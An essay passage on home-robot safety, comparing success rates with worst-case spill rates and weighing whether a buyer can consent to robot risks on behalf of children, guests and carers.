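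Participants reasonably read the success rate as a guide to whether the job would get done, but it doesn't measure danger. Suppose one robot carries pans of hot water successfully 95% of the time, but spills the water in one in ten of its failures. Another succeeds only 80% of the time, but it nearly always fails by refusing to lift the pan, and spills the water in only one in 1,000 of its failures. Per 1,000 pans, the first robot spills five and the second 0.2, so a buyer who chose by success rate would get 25 times as many spills.

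In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. One asked whether a failure would damage "anything or anyone", and another worried about a can landing on a tiled floor. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers report both common and worst-case failures. For a buyer with children, a worst case is useful only with an estimate of how often it happens, since "may spill hot water" would be true of both robots above.

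### Whether a householder can consent for others

An adult who lives alone and understands the risk has a strong claim to decide which robot to keep, just as they may own a chainsaw. A disabled person might reasonably accept a higher chance of injury in return for not depending on a carer. But very few homes contain only the buyer all the time.

Parents already make such decisions for their children. By the middle estimate above, an American under five has about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an emergency visit because of cooking, yet nobody expects parents to get the child's permission to cook. Parents also buy trampolines, which sent 26,156 under-fives to emergency departments in 2024. It would be odd to forbid a robot that was safer than cooking or a trampoline.

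But parental authority exists for the child's benefit. A parent can easily justify a robot that scalds children less often than the parent would. A robot that raises the child's risk to save the parent an hour a day is much harder to justify, though tired parents often make smaller trades of this kind. The trampoline comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the child enjoys the trampoline, which doesn't move around the home as a robot does.

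Guests have agreed to even less. A visitor can see a trampoline and keep off it, but may not know that a robot is about to come round the corner with a kettle, or what it does when something unexpected happens. By walking into a house, a guest seems to accept the ordinary risks that everybody understands, such as stairs and hot ovens. Robots may become one of those risks once they are common, but they aren't yet. An elderly parent who lives with the buyer may know the robot well but be in no position to object, and a visiting nurse is at work and can't simply leave.

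The buyer's consent is a reason to relax the limit on harm to the buyer, but not on harm to anyone else. Since a manufacturer can't know who will be in the room, the default settings should be designed for a room with a small child in it. An adult living alone could then unlock riskier tasks, such as carrying open pans, and the robot would return to the default when it detected a second person. This depends on the robot detecting a toddler behind a kitchen island, so the detector would need its own failure limit.
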